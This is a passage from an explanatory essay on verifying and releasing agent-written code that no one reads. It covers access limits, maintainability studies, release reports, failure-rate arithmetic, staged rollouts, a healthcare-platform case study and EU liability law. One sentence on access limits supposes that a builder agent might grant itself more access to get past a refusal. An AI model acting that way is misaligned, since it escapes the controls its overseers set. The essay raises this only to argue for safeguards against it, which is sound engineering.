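|---|---|---|
| Receipt writer | The items and prices of one order, and no network | Print a wrong total |
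| Order search | The orders of the customer who is logged in | Leave out an order |
| Payment code | Card details, and the bank's address on the network | Charge the wrong amount, or put card details in a reply |

This makes the secrecy requirement much easier to meet. Two runs of the shop that differ only in the card number give the receipt writer the same input, so what it prints cannot depend on the card number. That holds for any receipt writer, however badly an agent wrote it, so the team only has to check pairs of runs for the payment code.

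Limits on access also help with the weaknesses that agents handled worst in Wu and colleagues' tasks. If the network blocks every address except the bank's, the payment code cannot contact any other computer, whatever input it receives. The list of permitted addresses states the missing policy and is short enough for a person to read.

The payment code still needs the strongest checks, because it cannot work without its access. The boundaries also need checks, since limits on the receipt writer do not help if the payment code answers every request the receipt writer sends. Whatever enforces the limits becomes part of the trusted base. The builder should not be able to change the limits, because granting itself more access may be the easiest way for an agent to get past a refusal.

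### Whether unread code can still be changed

Software needs changes for as long as people use it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and added features with only the chatbot to help.

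The agent users built better websites at first but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better at adding features, but this advantage reversed once Balepur and colleagues allowed for the quality of the website each student started from. Agent users who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. These groups had only seven and six members, and the first group already knew more about web programming. Even that group averaged lower than the chatbot users, which suggests that reading an agent's changes provides only part of the understanding that comes from writing code.

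*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) summarises an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. Some wrote code with or without AI help, and others then extended it without AI. The second group worked about as fast and as well on both kinds of code. This is compatible with the students' result, because the students were returning to their own code, while Borg's second group had never seen the code they extended. AI help may reduce the advantage developers have when they return to their own code without making that code harder for others to change. A team that reads none of its code is in the same position as Borg's second group whenever it has to make a change by hand.

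Some teams knowingly accept this. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls the result "comprehension debt" and quotes a developer on working code that nobody understands: "When you later want to refactor it, you have no way to begin." Some developers in that study gave the faulty code back to an agent and relied on tests to judge the repair.

If agents do all the maintenance, they must be able to build on their own work. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

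Most of that drop came from old faults. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed hidden tests for earlier changes, and only 1.9% of the tasks that began from these faulty versions ended with every test passing. When the starting version passed all the earlier tests and didn't already contain a solution to the new task, the agents did as well as on the developers' code. A team can therefore prevent much of the decay by rerunning every earlier test, including the held-out ones, after each change. This evidence covers only three changes to mostly small projects, so it doesn't show what happens after hundreds of changes.

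### Regenerating the code instead

People who treat code as disposable would avoid upkeep by having an agent rewrite the program from its specification. Doing so may even improve security a little. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents wrote secure code at least as often when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled a gap in an existing function.

But users may rely on behaviour that the specification leaves out. Suppose the shop has always listed a customer's orders with the newest first, although the specification does not mention how to sort them. A warehouse's program treats the first entry as the latest order. An agent regenerates the shop's code, and the list now starts with the oldest order. Every test passes, but the warehouse sends out the wrong parcel. If users rely on 200 such details and each independently has a 99% chance of surviving regeneration, the chance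 that all of them survive is only about 13%.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, come close to testing this. They deleted the bodies of functions in real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a further change to both the rewritten and the original code. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents succeeded less often on the rewritten code, by up to 13 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity generally did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the tests had not covered. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5, and measured the effect on later programming, not on users.

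Before replacing the old program, a team can use differential testing to run recorded requests through both the old and new programs and compare the results. Someone then has to decide whether each difference matters, add the details worth keeping to the specification, and warn users who rely on behaviour that will be dropped. A security fix can also be lost when an agent rewrites the code, so the team should keep a test of the attack that each fix was meant to stop.

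## Deciding to release, watching the software run, and who answers for it

When an agent finishes a new version of the online shop, the team may have property tests, a mutation score, a proof for the code that recognises repeated orders, a security review and a satisfaction score. Somebody still has to decide whether to release it to customers. That person has read none of the code, so the decision depends heavily on how the team presents the evidence.

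### A status for every requirement

Sion and April propose a report that gives each requirement one of four statuses: verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. The report also lists the techniques behind each status, the strength of their support, and what nobody tested. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying a payment never causes a second charge | Violated | Order 17: lost connection, retry, two charges | Retries that reach two copies of the service at once |
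| Customers see only their own orders | Verified | 200,000 generated request sequences; tests kill every mutant of the access checks | Access by the shop's own staff |
| A refund goes to the card that paid | Partially verified | Tests of full refunds | Refunds to a card that has expired |
| Closing an account deletes the customer's data | Not verified | None | Everything, including backups |

The double charge is enough to block the release. Once the agent has fixed it, somebody has to decide whether to release the shop with the last two rows still open. That depends on how much harm a failure would do, which people who know the business can judge without reading code.

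An overall score would hide those rows. If 198 of 200 guarantees hold, the score is 99% whether the other two concern the wording of a receipt or the deletion of personal data. Sion and April give no overall score because there is no empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence into one number. Any weights used to combine a proof with a satisfaction score, for instance, would be guesses. A verdict of "block" without a reason isn't much better, since the cause may be a false oracle rather than a fault in the software.

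The team sets the required evidence in advance, in the Verification Contract, and should require more where a failure would do more harm. Sion and April suggest requiring tests that detect every mutant (a copy with a small deliberate change) of an access check, but accepting a few examples for a tool that formats text. They have not tested whether people make better release decisions with such a report than with an ordinary list of passed tests.

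Someone also has to act on the report. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the web company Vercel marks every agent run as success, flawed, blocked or manual, and releases only the successes. In a flawed run the agent built the wrong thing, in a blocked run it lacked something such as a password, and in a manual run it reached a step it may not take alone. When Osmani's own sample factory paused for his answer to a question, he did not know where to enter it. Rejections were also slow to resolve. One feature that passed every check the first time took seven minutes, while another that had two rejections and a human decision took 56.

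### What failure-free runs show

Suppose the shop's new version handles 3,000 test orders without a failure. If it fails on a share *p* of orders, the chance that *n* independent orders all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For a service that handles a million requests a day, the bound works out as follows:

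| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 successes are not enough to distinguish a perfect program from one that fails a few hundred times a day. After *n* successes and no failures, someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely should expect only about a 50% chance that the next *n* runs all succeed.

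If one of the runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. Fixing the fault does not lower the bound, because the repaired program is a new program and, strictly, the count of runs starts again from zero.

The bound holds only if the runs are a random sample of real use. Three thousand orders from customers who stay logged in provide no evidence about sessions that expire during payment, and a maintenance mode that a technician opens once a year will rarely appear in any sample. The runs also have to be independent, so 3,000 requests from one customer's session may provide little more evidence than a single run. The builder must not have used the runs to improve the program. The oracle also has to detect every failure. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

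### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cite a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years, and if the program changed, the earlier hours might no longer count.

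*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low rates. It also rejected two apparent workarounds. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, also require too much testing. Running several separately written versions side by side would help if they failed independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that.

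Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly argued that such requirements are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can demonstrate, as distinct from what they can achieve. A flight control program may well be as reliable as its specification demands, but nobody can show that by testing it before it flies.

These limits applied equally when people read every line, so they are not a reason to go back to reading. A proof makes so many runs unnecessary, but its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings still need evidence, which is subject to the same limits. An online shop has an easier task because it can test for a failure rate of one in a million and refund the customers it charges twice.

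### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a small share of real requests goes to the new version while the old one handles the rest, and the team increases the share if all is well. Suppose the shop starts with 1% of its million daily requests. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 will then cause about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day, and at the same 1% share the team would have to wait a month for a 95% chance of seeing it. The size and length of each stage determine which faults it can reveal.

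These requests come from real use, as the 3/*n* bound requires, provided the team chooses customers at random instead of starting with its own staff. Some faults will remain hidden, such as those that appear only at the end of the month or when every customer uses the new version at once.

Noticing a failure is harder, because nobody has worked out the right answer to a live request in advance. The team can compare the old and new versions, check certificates, and use run-time assertions, which are most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse. A small separate program between the shop and the bank could record each order number before passing on the charge, and reject any number it has already recorded. This would prevent a double charge instead of only reporting it. Each night, the team could also compare the shop's orders with the bank's statement.

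If something goes wrong, the team can roll back by sending all requests to the old version again. This works only if the old version can read the data that the new one has written, so the team should rehearse it. Rolling back stops further damage, but some of the damage already done may be permanent:

| Failure | What the shop can repair | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A page shows the wrong price | It can refund the difference | Sales to customers who went elsewhere |
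| Customers pay twice | It can refund the second charge | A payment that bounced because the account was empty |
| The new version overwrites old orders | It can restore them from a usable backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
| A stranger receives customers' addresses | It can stop the leak | The stranger's knowledge of the addresses |

Seemann similarly distinguishes benign errors, which people can correct once they find them, from serious ones. His examples of serious errors include the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which cost $327.6 million, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients deadly overdoses because it mishandled the timing of simultaneous events. He adds that less serious errors can still have real consequences, such as making people miss a flight.

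A staged release reduces how many people such a failure harms, but not how badly it harms them. If even one case would be unacceptable, the team needs strong evidence before the first stage. It can also add a limit that the software cannot override, such as a separate device that caps the radiation dose, or require a person to approve each action.

Every incident should lead to a new check. If an update to the phone app gave every retry a new order number and customers paid twice, Sion and April would add a guarantee or an open question to the Verification Contract, such as whether the shop should ask for confirmation before accepting two identical baskets within ten minutes. The team would then write a test and confirm that it fails on the version that caused the incident.

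### When the monitors were wrong

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which the monitoring kept failing. Coding agents had built a platform that a healthcare practice uses for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The woman in charge of it had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records.

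She controlled the project at the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. She approved or revised the plan for each feature before an agent built it. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by another agent with a fresh context before she tried it herself on a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the practice without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. She also decided which lessons the agents would carry from one session to the next. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

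"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. The project therefore recreated particular failures to confirm that the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with three published lists of security weaknesses and the US security rules for health data, none of which had guided the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). This suggests that the project had found most of the well-known risks by learning from incidents and hostile reviews, but not that the platform was secure.

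Trying the platform worked well for checking visible behavior, such as whether a page behaved as intended. She had to rely on other software to report whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it did not count missing checks. If 80 out of 100 checks pass, 5 fail and 15 never finish, this method gives a pass rate of 94% instead of 80%.

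The most serious incident began when a monitor misclassified a legitimate long-running job as a failure. It repeatedly tried to repair the job automatically, which disrupted the platform.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, which a team can turn into questions to ask of any check:

| Question | In the online shop |
|---|---|
| Does the check observe the intended outcome, or only something that usually goes with it? | Restore last night's backup on a spare computer and count the orders, instead of confirming that the backup job finished |
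| Is there evidence that the check ran? | Have every check report daily, and raise an alarm if one is silent |
| Do missing and empty results stay visible? | Divide the number of passes by the number of checks that should have run |
| Could a wrong result immediately set off a harmful action? | Let the monitor roll back one release by itself, then make it call a person |

The last question matters for staged releases because an automatic rollback is also an automated repair. A rollback triggered by a false alarm may remove a security fix and reopen the vulnerability.

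This is a single case, and the woman who ran the project helped create its safeguards, so she may have judged them kindly. The reviewing agents also used the same family of models as the builder. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that her methods reduced defects. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because she had little reason to invent them and the researchers looked for incidents in the project's records.

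### Who signs

Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court cannot send a language model to prison. Seemann does not think such outcomes are necessarily fair. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where individual developers had to take the blame, and warns companies to consider liability carefully before they leave all the coding to AI.

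He expects people to take the risk anyway and compares them to drivers who use Tesla's self-driving system. Denmark's traffic authority approved the system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible. Unlike a driver, who can watch the road, someone who signs off on unread software has only the evidence to go on. Their signature is worth little unless they understand the report and have the authority to refuse. Because Sion and April's report links every verdict to its evidence, it also records what the signer knew at the time.

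Aviation has stricter rules about who may produce the evidence. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on how much harm its failure could do. Sion and April note that this level determines which verification activities are necessary and how independent they must be. One reason to regulate the process this way is that testing cannot show that software fails as rarely as aircraft require.

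The standard dates from 2011, so it does not settle whether a fresh copy of the builder's model counts as independent. Sion and April suggest that companies specify and audit agents' independence as they already do for human verifiers, and that they never accept the builder's own tests as evidence for a release.

### What EU law changes on 9 December 2026

After StrongDM described its factory, Stanford Law School asked who would be liable if the software failed: the engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It also noted that AI-built products still come with the same "AS IS" disclaimers as software that people wrote and reviewed. Customers had no standard for judging whether a satisfaction score was high enough, and nobody offered a warranty based on such a score.

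The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will soon make manufacturers liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective software, even if they were not at fault. It covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and it treats whoever develops the software as the manufacturer. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract, so an "AS IS" clause does not protect them from an injured person's claim. An AI company whose model supplied only source code might escape liability, because the directive does not count source code by itself as a product, but no court has yet ruled on this.

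The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Because the directive is addressed to governments, injured people in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for a national law before they can use the new rules against a company.

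The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. A customer could therefore bring a claim if a faulty app destroyed their family photos. Customers could not claim under the directive for the online shop's double charge, because it excludes purely financial losses, or for a leak of their addresses. They have to rely on other laws for those, such as contract and data protection law. A separate directive on liability for AI would have gone further, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted such rules back and the centre-right opposed them.

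An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an easily understandable form. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. A company that cannot explain its own unread code will struggle to rebut either presumption. A good release report would help, though it could also show that the company knew nobody had tested the part that failed.

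The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge does not matter. If a careful reader or a better verifier would have found the fault, the company cannot use this defence, even if nobody looked. Finland's version of the law does not allow the defence at all.

Liability also continues after the release. The manufacturer is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm caused by its failure to supply a necessary security update. For a team whose agents release changes every day, each change is a new source of liability. Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure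 of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A team that reads no code therefore needs logs and tools that let it work out what happened within three days.

Injured people can usually bring a claim under the liability directive for up to ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. By then, the model that wrote the code may no longer be available and the people who approved it may have left. The team should therefore keep every released version with its specification, tests and release report.
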